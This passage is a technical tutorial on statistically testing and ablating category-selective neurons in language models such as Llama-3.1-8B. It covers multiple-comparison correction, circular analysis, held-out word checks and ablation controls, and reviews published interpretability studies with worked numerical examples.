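| 20 | 6.5 | 2.06 | 93% |
| 50 | 5.7 | 1.15 | 79% |
| 200 | 5.4 | 0.54 | 65% |
| 2,000 | 5.3 | 0.17 | 55% |

A study of nouns and verbs could easily use 2,000 words, which is more than the number of common animal names in English. With that many words, the t-tests would select neurons whose activations barely distinguish nouns from verbs. Researchers can prevent this by requiring a minimum effect size, such as d = 1, which they should choose before looking at the results.

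With 20 words per category, the minimum d often excludes no additional neurons. Every neuron in the running example is tested on the same number of words, so t is always d times √10, and requiring d ≥ 1 is the same as requiring t ≥ 3.16. Bonferroni and the Benjamini–Hochberg example above both already require a larger t. The minimum matters when the word lists are long or when a looser selection rule accepts smaller differences.

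*Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) uses both measures to compare neuron activations for original and AI-written texts. It applies Welch's test to 98,304 neurons with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.001/98,304, or about 10⁻⁸. It then ranks the neurons by absolute d and keeps the top 500 for closer study.

A large d does not rule out chance, though. Even in a list of pure noise, the top neurons have a large d because the researcher selected them for it. Selection also makes real effects look too large. With 20 words per category, a neuron whose true d is 1 can pass the Bonferroni threshold only if its measured d is at least 2. To estimate the true size, the researcher needs words that were not used to select the neurons.

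### Comparing layers

A natural next step is to plot the number of selected neurons in each layer. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would select about 717 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer by chance, so a model without any selective neurons would produce a flat plot near that number.

Counts of selective neurons can mislead when layers or models differ in size. *Agaram 2.5B* reports 177,434 neurons selective for Tamil script in the larger Gemma 4 31B and 112,978 in the version of Agaram it examined, but these are 14% of Gemma's neurons and 44% of Agaram's. It cautions that these shares don't measure what the models know, and that the models also differ in architecture, tokenizer and training data.

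The researcher also has to decide whether to correct within each layer or over the whole model. Within one layer, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/14,336, which lowers the required t from 6.5 to about 5.4. This threshold is appropriate if the researcher chose the layer in advance. If it is applied separately to all 32 layers, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 80%, assuming the layers are independent.

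Running Benjamini–Hochberg separately in each layer also gives the layers different p-value thresholds. A layer with many small p-values gets a more lenient threshold, so a neuron with p = 0.001 might pass in layer 20 and fail in layer 3. The plot would then exaggerate the difference between the layers. Correcting over the whole model applies the same threshold to every layer.

The 5% false discovery rate applies to the whole list of selected neurons, not to each layer. If 100 of 2,000 selected neurons are false positives, spread evenly, each layer has about three. Three hardly matter in a layer with 200 selected neurons, but in a layer with only five, most of the selected neurons are probably false positives. The same problem affects any subset the researcher picks out afterwards, such as the tool-selective neurons.

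A plot of the number of selective neurons in each layer is more informative after subtracting the number expected by chance. To estimate that number, the researcher can shuffle the word labels many times, repeat the tests, and average each layer's counts. The spread of these counts also shows how much a layer's count can vary by chance. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) makes a similar correction for probes, which are classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations. Its probes predict a word's identity and inflection from each layer's residual stream at that word, and it reports their accuracy minus the accuracy on a control task.

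### What late layers respond to

The layer profile may not show where the model processes the target word's meaning. At "horse", the model predicts the next token, and much of that computation happens in its later layers. In GPT-2 models, neurons that respond to particular words are mostly in the first two layers. Selective neurons in the earliest layers may therefore be responding to particular words, while those in the last layers may be helping to predict the next token.

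*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) describes the logit lens, a technique for following a model's prediction as it forms. It applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer and checks which next token is most likely. *Future Lens* (2023) found that, with its best method, the next token was easiest to decode from the last layer, while tokens further ahead were easiest to decode from the middle layers.

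Information about the current token changes less steadily across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from the residual stream. Their accuracy was very high in the earliest layers, fell in the middle ones, partly recovered, and fell again near the end. The paper warns against assuming that a model moves smoothly from words to meanings as depth increases.

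A late neuron can therefore separate animals from tools because the two categories make different next words likely. For example, a neuron that raises the probability of "race" might be active at "horse" and "dog" but not at "hammer". It should also be active at "arms" and "drag", which are not animals but often come before "race". Running a few such words through the model would quickly test this explanation.

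The researcher can also compare the model's predictions after the two sets of target words. In "Behind the barn they found the ___", a full stop may be the most likely next token after words from both categories, but "and" could be more likely after "hammer" than after "horse". Choosing frames with similar predictions reduces the problem but can't fully remove it, because animal and tool words typically have different continuations.

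### Two studies that tested units for significance

*Topoformer* and the TopoLM study by Rathi and colleagues both tested units in language models for differences between categories, but neither tested MLP neurons. Both trained their models so that units close together on a grid would respond similarly, so a chance difference in one unit will tend to appear in its neighbours too. A patch of significant units is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

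*Topoformer* ran its t-tests on the attention keys in the last layer of a 16-layer model. It compared animate with inanimate sentences, concrete with abstract ones, and descriptions of seeing with descriptions of movement. All three contrasts gave strong effects, and their maps use a colour scale that runs to p = 10⁻¹⁰. The maps for the minimal pairs use a scale that runs only to p = 0.01, a level about 1% of units would reach by chance. The paper mentions no correction for multiple tests, which matters much more for the minimal pairs than for the strongest results on meaning.

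Despite the small p-values, the average pattern of activity over all the units was very similar for animate and inanimate sentences. A BERT-type model without the spatial training showed the same similarity. Suppose one unit averages 5.0 for animate sentences and 5.2 for inanimate ones, while another averages −3.0 and −3.1. The two patterns are almost perfectly correlated because the units differ far more from each other than between categories. Both differences can still be highly significant if each unit varies little from sentence to sentence. Calling the first one an "inanimate unit" would be misleading, since it is almost as active for animate sentences.

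Rathi and colleagues tested the 784 output units of each attention and MLP block in a 12-layer model. They mapped noun and verb units at a false discovery rate of 5%, but their main measure was how strongly units with similar preferences clustered on the grid. For nouns versus verbs, the clustering index was 0.48, compared with 0.11 for a control model without the spatial training. Averaging neighbouring units, as a brain scanner effectively does, raised the index to 0.81 and 0.60 respectively, so much of the apparent clustering in the control model came from the averaging.

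The index measures where selective units are, not how many there are or how selective they are. The control model scored about the same for concrete words (0.11) as for abstract ones (0.12). The stronger clustering for concrete words in TopoLM therefore isn't evidence that an ordinary model has more units that distinguish concrete nouns from concrete verbs than units that distinguish abstract nouns from abstract verbs. The index can't be applied to Llama because its neurons have no meaningful positions within a layer.

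Rathi and colleagues also tested the Topoformer model on the same words. When they compared 288 pairs of nouns with 288 pairs of verbs, 10.61% of the units were significant. When they used 40 nouns and 40 verbs per comparison, no units were significant for either concrete or abstract words. They suggest that the model did poorly on nouns and verbs partly because its spatial training covers only attention, which mainly tracks relationships between tokens, and these stimuli were one or two words long. The number of stimuli may explain the difference between the two results. If each pair counted as one observation, a unit in the larger test could be significant with a d of about 0.23. With 40 words per category, the same p-value requires a d of about 0.64.

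## Checking what the selected neurons respond to

The selection step produces a list of neurons, each with a t statistic and an effect size. These effect sizes are too large because the researcher used the same words to select the neurons and to measure the effects. Also, a neuron that does respond differently to the animal words and the tool words may be responding to something other than animals or tools. Testing the neurons on new words addresses both problems.

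### Circular analysis

Suppose no neuron in Llama-3.1-8B distinguishes animals from tools and the researcher keeps the top 1% by absolute t. Those 4,587 neurons would have an average absolute d of about 0.98. A chart of their activations would show a clear gap between the categories, but the gap would disappear on 40 new words.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call the mistake of using the same data to select something and then to measure it circular analysis, or "double dipping". They checked the 134 fMRI brain-imaging studies that five leading journals published in 2008. They found that 42% contained at least one such analysis, and another 14% gave too little detail to judge. Some of the distortions may be small, and a study's main claim may rest on other results, so they did not conclude that all these studies were wrong.

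The distortion can also be very large. In one demonstration, people in a scanner judged either whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used all the data to pick voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. When they picked the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the type of object. Splitting the data for the classifier had not prevented the distortion, because the voxels had been selected using both halves.

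Correcting for multiple tests doesn't prevent this inflation, as the earlier Bonferroni example showed. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, measured it for MLP neurons. They used d′, a measure similar to Cohen's d, to score how well single neurons picked out a concept. In a representative model, the score was about 6 on the data used to select the neurons and about 2 on held-out data. A score of 2 is still large, but several concepts scored lower than the pseudo-concepts used as a baseline.

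### Splitting by word

The split-half procedure for the running example has five steps:

1. Divide the 20 animal words at random into two groups of ten, and do the same with the tools. All ten sentences for a word stay together.
2. Run the t-tests on the first half of the words and select neurons. Record whether each one is higher for animals or for tools.
3. Measure each selected neuron's d on the second half, counting it as negative if the direction has reversed.
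4. Swap the halves and repeat.
5. Shuffle the category labels among the 40 words and run steps 1 to 4 again, many times. The results show what the procedure gives when the categories mean nothing.

Splitting by sentence instead would leave "hammer" in both halves. Suppose that neurons have no preference for either category, but differences between words account for 80% of the variance within each category. Across these neurons, the category difference in five of the frames would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the difference in the other five. The top 1% in the first five frames would have an average d of about 0.98 there and about 0.9 in the other five, so the check would seem to confirm their preference even though they have none.

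Halving the word lists makes selection much less reliable. With ten words per category instead of 20, the absolute t a neuron needs to pass the Bonferroni threshold rises from about 6.5 to about 8.5, or a d of about 3.8. If there are enough suitable words, it's better to select with all 40 and check with a separate list. Otherwise, the researcher can use cross-validation, for example by selecting on 32 words, measuring on the other eight, and repeating until every word has been held out once. Kriegeskorte and colleagues stress that the selection must be redone in every round. Each round therefore gives a different list of neurons, and the average result applies to the procedure rather than to any one list.

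The held-out words are no longer an independent check if the researcher uses them to make further choices. It is circular again to keep only the neurons that did well on the held-out words and then report their d from those same words. It is also circular to try several thresholds and report the one with the best held-out result.

### Whether two halves select the same units

A researcher can also select units separately on each half of the data and count those that appear in both lists. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for their 67 points of grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using activations at the last token of each sentence.

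The overlaps given earlier, 63% to 95% with the real labels and about 1% with relabelled grammatical sentences, are averages over these models. Two random selections of 1% of units would also share 1% of their units, so the overlap in the relabelled control was almost exactly at chance.

The relabelling would reveal units selected for reasons unrelated to the labels, such as unusually large activations. It can't reveal units that respond to some accidental feature of the ungrammatical sentences, because it uses no ungrammatical sentences. The split was also by sentence pair, so the same words could occur in both halves. Tests on sentences from other studies are more convincing here. For subject-verb agreement and one other type of grammar, units selected on those sentences overlapped more than chance with units selected on the main sentences (p = 0.03).

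Another control replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with one of similar length and frequency. Of the agreement units, 13.3% were also among the units most responsive to these swaps. Different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other points of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. However, the agreement units overlapped more with the word-swap units than with the units for other grammatical errors, so some of them may respond to word changes in general.

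Setting the selected units to zero lowered the models' accuracy on held-out sentence pairs by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek's model to 20.9 in Gemma. The gap between selected and random units was smaller when the study replaced activations with a mean value (7.9 points against 5.8) or ablated 5% of units instead of 1% (15.2 against 12.7). Accuracy did not fall significantly more for the points of grammar with the most consistent units, so a high overlap between halves is not evidence that the model depends on the units.

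Overlap can be low even when the selected neurons do respond to the category, because the selection may include different members of a group of similar neurons each time. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examined neurons that a classifier had linked to false statements by language models. The neurons came from highly correlated clusters, and the selection was only moderately stable when the data were resampled. That type of classifier favours using few neurons, so it tends to pick one from each cluster more or less arbitrarily. A t-test scores every neuron separately, so near-duplicates usually pass together, but a top-1% cut-off can still include some neurons in a cluster and exclude others. If a neuron is selected in only one half of the data, its t statistic in the other half shows whether it narrowly missed the cut-off.

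### When a few words carry the difference

For each selected neuron, the researcher should plot the 40 word averages as labelled dots, with animals in one column and tools in another. This is the quickest way to see what a high t is based on.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on ten of the tool words and zero on every other word. Its t is about 4.4, which passes the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold of 4.1 from the earlier example. The plot shows that the ten tools are "knife", "saw", "axe", "chisel" and others with a cutting edge, so the neuron may respond to sharp things. The researcher can test this with blunt tools that weren't in the original list and with sharp things that aren't tools, such as "thorn" and "fang".

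Leaving out one word at a time and recomputing t would not reveal this, because the lowest t would still be about 4.0. That check is most useful for lists of neurons ranked by the difference in means or by a test on individual sentences. The neuron that responds only to "hammer" had a t of 3.2 in the sentence-level test, but its difference disappears when "hammer" is left out.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that many single-word neurons had several near-duplicates that responded to the same word, so five "hammer" neurons in a list of tool neurons are not five independent findings.

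The same study compared explanations of a neuron by how much of its variance each one accounts for. An explanation here is any yes-or-no property of a token, such as being a tool:

$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma_0^2 + \beta\,\sigma_1^2}{\sigma^2}$$

β is the share of tokens with the property, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$ are the neuron's variances among tokens with and without it, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance over all tokens. For the invented neuron's 40 word averages, "is a tool" accounts for 33% of the variance and "is a cutting tool" for 100%. For a neuron that responds only to "hammer", "is a tool" accounts for less than 3%.

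### Word form or meaning

A neuron can respond to the spelling of words, or to the tokens themselves, without responding to their meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa, in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated the two by comparing pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design. The word "fall" can illustrate it:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "fall" (season) and "fall" (season) | "fall" (season) and "fall" (drop) |
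| Different word | "fall" (season) and "autumn" | "fall" (season) and "kitchen" |

They used 407 nouns and verbs and nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, they measured how similar the MLP activations were at the two target words. A shared word mattered more than a shared meaning in every model. In Llama 2 70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for one word with two meanings and 0.076 for two words with the same meaning. They repeated the test on three of the models with 20 nouns in sentences from Wikipedia and got the same result.

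To compare layers, Ait Hou and Hwa divided the gap between these two conditions by the full range, from unrelated words to the same word in the same sense. In GPT-2, this ratio fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. Word form matters most in early layers, so candidate tool neurons there need the closest checking.

Ait Hou and Hwa counted a neuron as selective for sense if its d between two senses of a word was above 2. Few neurons met this threshold, and some of those may have met it by chance, because each sense had only 5 to 15 sentences. With five sentences per sense, about 1.3% of neurons with no preference would have a d above 2, but with ten, only about 0.03% would.

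Without using the sense labels, they also identified the neurons that responded most consistently and specifically to each word. In GPT-2, 67.3% of these neurons had a d below 0.5 between senses, and only 0.1% had a d above 2.

Another of their results may be circular. A classifier using the sense-selective neurons identified the sense of a word with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9% for neurons that did not distinguish the senses. They report testing the classifier on left-out sentences, but don't mention leaving those sentences out when selecting the neurons. If the selection used every sentence, the 91.1% is too high. This could also explain the 41.9%, because choosing neurons whose average activations for the senses match over all the sentences can push a classifier below chance when one sentence is left out.

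For the running example, three kinds of new words can separate form from meaning:

- **Synonyms.** A neuron that responds at "spanner" should also respond at "wrench", and one that responds at "pig" should respond at "hog".
- **Translations.** Llama-3.1-8B can process several languages, so the researcher can put French words such as "marteau" (hammer) into French frames. They share little spelling with the English words.
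- **Ambiguous words.** "Crane" and "mouse" were unsuitable for the search but are useful here. An animal neuron should be more active at "On the marsh they photographed the crane" than at "On the building site they repaired the crane". A neuron that responds to the word's form should be about equally active at both.

The two "crane" sentences have different contexts, so they also need the earlier check for context effects, one token before the target.

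Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on neurons that are most active near a particular number. They compared each neuron's activations for numbers written as digits ("17") with its activations for the same numbers written as words ("seventeen"). In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the average correlation was 0.59 to 0.70. For randomly chosen neurons it was 0.30 to 0.51, so a correlation of 0.5 would have been weak evidence. Tests with synonyms need the same baseline.

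### Frequency and other correlated properties

Even carefully matched lists can differ slightly in frequency, length or some other property that a neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 0.5 for every tenfold fall in word frequency and doesn't otherwise depend on whether the word names a tool. If the tool words are on average a third as common as the animal words, the neuron's average activation will be about 0.24 higher for tools. With a standard deviation of 0.3 within each category, that gives a d of 0.8.

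The researcher can look for the same trend within a single category. If the neuron responds to word frequency, it should be more active for rare animal names than for common ones. With 20 words, though, a correlation must be at least 0.44 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test will often miss weaker trends.

A stronger test uses held-out words that reverse the difference in frequency, such as common tools ("knife", "hammer") and rare animals ("stoat", "ibex"). A neuron that responds to frequency will be more active for these animals, while a tool neuron will still be more active for tools. The same approach works for length or number of senses. If there are too few words to reverse the difference, a regression of activation on both category and frequency can estimate their separate effects, but the estimates become very uncertain when the two are strongly correlated.

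### Adding more categories

Passing all these checks still doesn't make a neuron selective for animals or tools. The five invented neurons below have the same difference of 2.0 between animals and tools. With 20 words per category and a standard deviation of 1.0, they all have a t of 6.3. Their averages for four other categories are very different:

| Neuron | Animals | Tools | People | Plants | Vehicles | Furniture | Likely description |
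|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Animals |
| B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Living things |
| C | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | Things that move |
| D | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | Everything except tools |
| E | 0.0 | −2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Tools, with negative activation |

Neuron D is selective for tools, because they are the only category that suppresses it, but a researcher who saw only the first two columns would probably call it an animal neuron, along with A, B and C. Tools activate neuron E, since its activation is close to zero for every other category, though its low value for tools might also look like suppression.

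Comparing animals with the average of all the other categories is not strict enough. Neuron B responds almost equally to animals and people, but its average for the other categories is 0.76, and the test against their 100 words gives a t of about 4.8. It's better to compare animals with each category separately and use the weakest result, which for neuron B is a t of 0.3, from the comparison with people. Requiring all five comparisons to be significant needs no correction for the number of categories, because a neuron that responds equally to animals and people can pass only if that particular comparison is significant by chance. The correction for the number of neurons is still needed.

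Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used a stricter criterion of this kind, which they call conjunctive, to look for units involved in reasoning about other people's minds. Their units were outputs of whole transformer layers. One of their localizers had several target sets, including stories about false beliefs and about desires, and several control sets, including descriptions of people. The usual method pools all the targets and all the controls, so one unusual set can produce a difference by itself.

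The comparison with new categories also needs new animal words. Selection favours neurons that happen to have high activations for the original 20 animals, so with those same words they will also seem to prefer animals to plants. Among neurons with no real preference, those in the top 1% that were selected as higher for animals would show an average d of about 0.5 for animals over plants from this bias alone. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a similar case, with a brain region equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in D. They selected voxels by comparing A with D, then compared A with B in the same data. The region seemed significantly more active in A than in B in 20 of 100 simulations, when only about five would be expected by chance.

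The most informative new categories are similar to the original ones. For a candidate tool neuron, these include musical instruments, weapons, toys and cups, which people also hold. They can show whether the neuron responds to tools or to anything people hold, which matching the original lists couldn't do. The new words also need sentence frames that suit every category. "Nobody at the auction wanted the ___" works for furniture and vehicles but not for nurses.

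No set of noun categories can cover everything a neuron responds to. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* says that most neurons combine several concepts. A final check is therefore to run ordinary text through the model and read the passages where the neuron's activation is highest and lowest. The study used 2 million tokens of varied text to find such passages. If a supposed tool neuron is most active at minus signs in computer code, the researcher should describe it as a neuron that separates the tested tools from the tested animals, rather than as a tool neuron.

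## Testing whether the neurons matter by ablating them

A neuron can respond differently to animals and tools without affecting the model's predictions. The tokens "horse" and "hammer" start with different vectors, so the residual stream differs between them from the first layer on. Even a neuron with random input weights would respond somewhat differently to the two. Whether that difference affects the predictions depends on what the later layers do with it.

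Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, estimate a neuron's importance with a score that makes this explicit:

$$(a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{alternative}}) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on two versions of a prompt. The second is the gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for the right answer, *m*, changes when the activation changes slightly. A t-test uses only the first factor. Suppose one neuron's activation differs by 2.0 between "horse" and "hammer" and its gradient is 0.001, so it scores 0.002. Another neuron's activation differs by only 0.3, but its gradient is 0.1, so it scores 0.03. The second neuron's score is fifteen times as high, yet a t-test could easily rank it lower.

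The score is only an approximation, because a gradient describes small changes. Ablation makes the full change and measures what happens.

### Zero, mean and patched ablation

Ablating neuron *j* replaces its activation $a_j$ with another value $a'_j$, which adds $(a'_j - a_j)\,v_j$ to the residual stream. Suppose a neuron averages 6.0 at animal words and 5.0 at tool words, and the researcher ablates it at "horse":

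| Type of ablation | New value | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6.0 |
| Mean over both categories | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Patched, with the value from "hammer" | 5.0 | −1.0 |

Zero ablation makes by far the largest change here, but most of that change is unrelated to animals, because the neuron is nearly as active for tools. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, warn that activations are seldom zero, so setting them to zero can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. If its performance then drops, we can't tell whether the neuron was important or the state was abnormal. This concern applies less to neurons that are already close to zero for most words, as many MLP neurons are.

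Mean ablation is gentler, but the mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron has an activation of 4.0 at half of the animal words and zero at every other word, its mean over the 40 words is 1.0. Mean ablation then raises its activation at "hammer" from zero to 1.0, which could harm the model's answers about tools. The mean also has to cover both categories, because a mean over animal words alone would preserve the neuron's average response to animals.

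Patched ablation, or activation patching, replaces each neuron's value with its value on another input, so the new value is one the neuron actually produces. But a value from "hammer" also gives the model evidence for the wrong answer, so patching can lower accuracy more than removing the information would. If the researcher patches only some neurons, the combination of values can still be unusual.

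### An ablation experiment for animals and tools

The experiment needs a measure of how the model uses the category. Hanna and colleagues use prompts such as "Roses are a type of", where the model should continue with "flower", and compare the probability of "flower" with that of "gem". For the running example, the prompts could be "The horse is a type of" and "The hammer is a type of", with held-out words as the nouns. The researcher records how often the right label is the most probable of "animal", "tool", "vehicle" and "plant". Recording the labels' log-probabilities is also useful, because accuracy changes only when the labels' ranking does.

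It's better to take the replacement values from a third category, such as furniture, than to swap them between animal and tool prompts. Replacing the animal neurons' values at "horse" with those from "chair" removes their response to animals, while the same replacement at "hammer" changes their values very little. If the values were swapped between "horse" and "hammer", the animal neurons would lose their animal response at "horse" and gain one at "hammer". The model would then do worse on both sets of prompts, even if these neurons had nothing to do with tools, so the test couldn't separate animal neurons from tool neurons.

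The code uses the same kind of pre-hook as the recording script, except that it returns a changed vector:

```python
def patch_neurons(neurons, values, target):
    def hook(module, inputs):
        h = inputs[0].clone()
        h[0, target, neurons] = values.to(h)
        return (h,)
    return hook

handle = model.model.layers[12].mlp.down_proj.register_forward_pre_hook(
    patch_neurons(neurons, values, target))
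# run the prompt and save the label probabilities, then:
handle.remove()
```

If the script never removes the hook that ablates the neurons, every later measurement will include the ablation. A quick way to check the hook is to patch in the neurons' own values from the same prompt, which should leave the output unchanged.

Ablating only at the target token leaves the rest of the sentence intact, but it can't test whether last-layer neurons matter for the label. The model predicts "animal" at "of", several tokens after "horse", and a neuron's output at "horse" can only reach "of" through attention in a later layer. No layer follows the last one, so ablating its neurons at "horse" has exactly zero effect on the label. It can only change the prediction of the token right after "horse".

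These invented results, with 500 neurons in each set, would be good evidence that the neurons matter for their own category:

| Neurons ablated | Drop for animals | Drop for tools | Drop for vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-selective | 24 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| Tool-selective | 2 points | 19 points | 3 points |
| Random, matched | 2 points | 2 points | 1 point |

Ablating each set of neurons lowers accuracy on one category and spares the other, which general damage to the model wouldn't do. If ablating the animal neurons lowered accuracy by 24 points on animals and 22 on tools, the model would most likely have become worse at the task as a whole. Ablating only the animal neurons would also be risky, because animal questions might simply be easier to disrupt than tool questions.

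For each selected neuron, the researcher should draw a random neuron from the same layer with a similar average absolute activation at the target words. The layer matters because damage in an early layer has more layers to spread through. With patching, matching the size of the change in activation is better than matching the activation itself, because otherwise the control neurons may barely change. Neurons also differ in the length of their output vectors $v_j$, so the most exact match uses the size of the change multiplied by the length of $v_j$.

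Ablating a few random sets of neurons isn't enough to show how much the damage varies from set to set. If ablating the selected neurons does more damage than ablating any of 100 random sets, the p-value is about 0.01. With only three random sets, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25.

A large drop in performance doesn't mean that the researcher has found all the neurons involved, because, as Hanna and colleagues point out, removing only some of them can be enough to harm performance. If performance doesn't drop, other neurons may have supplied the same information. A useful extra test is to record the animal neurons' values at "horse" and patch them into the same neurons at "hammer". If the model then calls the hammer an animal, those neurons are enough to change its answer, at least when the rest of the network is working normally.

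### Ablating language-selective units

In *The LLM Language Network*, the best-known ablation study of units chosen by t-tests, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) compared language with non-language. They gave models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 nonwords, all from the brain-imaging localizer. They recorded the output of every transformer block at the last token, ran Welch's t-test on each coordinate, or unit, and ranked the units by t from most to least sentence-selective. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 1% is 1,310 of 131,072 units.

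These units are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons. Setting one of these coordinates to zero in a block's output erases everything that earlier layers had added to it, whereas ablating an MLP neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input to at most 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. Tokenizers usually split nonwords into several pieces, so the models probably received only the first few nonwords of each string, and the last token may often have been a fragment of an unfinished one. Some of the selected units could respond to this truncation rather than to the lack of meaning. In a check on new material, however, the units responded more strongly to sentences than to scrambled words or nonwords, and more strongly to language than to arithmetic or C++ code.

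The ablation experiment used ten models with up to 13 billion parameters and three sets of language tests. SyntaxGym and BLiMP test grammar, and GLUE tests broader understanding, such as judging whether a review is positive. The control was three random sets of units per model, drawn from all the units outside the selected set. Averaging the published scores over the ten models and three tests gives:

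| Share of units ablated | Score without language-selective units | Score without random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

In several models, ablating the selected 1% of units removed almost all language ability. Gemma-7B's accuracy on BLiMP fell from 82% to 49%, about the 50% expected from guessing. When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", the ablated Mistral-7B kept repeating the word "fool". It finished the sentence correctly when the same number of random units were ablated instead.

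These units clearly matter more than random ones, but it is harder to establish what they matter for. Language models receive every task as text, and AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't do any task without its language units. So the experiment has no equivalent of the tool questions, which a model with damaged animal neurons should still answer well. The results would be much the same whether the ablation removed only the model's language ability or damaged the model in general.

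#### Mixed results for reasoning and social tasks

AlKhamissi and colleagues then looked for units involved in demanding reasoning and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. For reasoning, they compared 100 sums using numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 sums using numbers up to 20. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about someone with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. They averaged the activations over all the tokens and ablated the top 1% of units in ten models trained to follow instructions.

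Ablating the reasoning units lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions from 37.5% to 34.3%, while ablating random units lowered it to 35.7%. Three of the ten models showed the expected pattern, with larger losses on harder questions. The clearest case was Phi-3.5, which fell from 40% to 32% without the reasoning units but scored 42% without random ones.

The theory-of-mind test, ToMi, has short stories in which someone moves an object and the model has to say where a character will look for it. Ablating the selected units lowered average accuracy from 64.9% to 60.0%, and ablating random units lowered it to 60.1%, so overall the selection made almost no difference. On the false-belief questions alone, ablating the selected units lowered accuracy slightly more, from 61.7% to 50.9%, compared with 53.8% for random units.

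The results varied widely between models. On false beliefs, Llama-3.1-8B lost 16 percentage points without the selected units and 4 without random ones, which looks like good evidence of specialization. But Qwen2.5-3B lost 5 points without the selected units and 35 without random ones, so testing only that model would have led to the opposite conclusion.

### Could outliers explain the damage?

Hanna and colleagues object that the language results may have little to do with language. Some units in language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even storing these outliers less precisely can ruin a model's performance. They argue that a search for large differences in activation is likely to select such units because all their values are large. Setting these units to zero would then damage the model regardless of what they respond to. Hanna and colleagues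 base this argument on earlier findings about outliers, not on an inspection of the units that AlKhamissi and colleagues selected.

Selecting units with a t-test doesn't favor outliers just because their values are large, since rescaling a unit's values leaves t unchanged. Ranking units by the raw difference in means would favor them.

An outlier can still get a high t if its value varies little within each condition. Suppose a unit's mean is 100 in one condition and 102 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. The difference is only 2% of the unit's value, but it is two standard deviations, and with 240 inputs per condition, t would be about 22. Zero ablation would then remove the whole value of 102 to test whether a difference of 2 matters.

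Zeroing an outlier still makes a much larger change than zeroing an ordinary unit, and the change can spread to every other coordinate because Llama's layers divide the residual stream by its overall size before using it. If one coordinate out of 4,096 is 100 times as large as the rest, removing it makes all the others about 86% larger after this division. For a coordinate 20 times as large as the rest, the increase is only about 5%, so this effect matters mainly for the most extreme outliers.

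The random controls don't settle the question, because AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't match them by layer or size. If outliers are rare, most small random sets will miss them, but a larger set will occasionally include one. That could explain why ablating 0.5% of Gemma-2B's units at random lowered the average score by less than a point, while ablating 1% lowered it by more than nine.

The pattern of damage also differs between models. Gemma-2B lost 24 points with its top 46 language units ablated and 31 with all 368 ablated, as one would expect if a few units were critical. Llama-3.1-8B lost less than 2 points with its top 163 ablated and 21 with all 1,310 ablated. A few outliers at the top of the ranking can't explain the 21-point loss, though there may be some further down.

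To test the objection, one could ablate only the selected units with unusually large values, and then only the other selected units. One could also repeat the experiment with mean ablation, which leaves an outlier near its usual value. For the grammar units of Kryvosheieva and colleagues, switching from zero to mean ablation reduced the advantage over random units from about 6 points to about 2. This suggests that the choice of ablation matters a lot for residual-stream units, even when a t-test picked them.

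### Are the selected units the important ones?

Jamaa and colleagues ran a larger follow-up with the same ten false-belief and ten photograph stories and the same 100 hard and 100 easy sums. They set the top 1% of units to zero in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. As controls, they zeroed 15 random sets of units per model and the "bottom" 1% of units. They used three benchmarks for each localizer, so the conclusions don't rest on a single test.

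Ablating the selected units did not harm performance significantly more than ablating the controls on any benchmark. On the maths questions, ablating the bottom units did significantly more harm than ablating either the selected or the random ones. Ablating the arithmetic units also harmed performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did.

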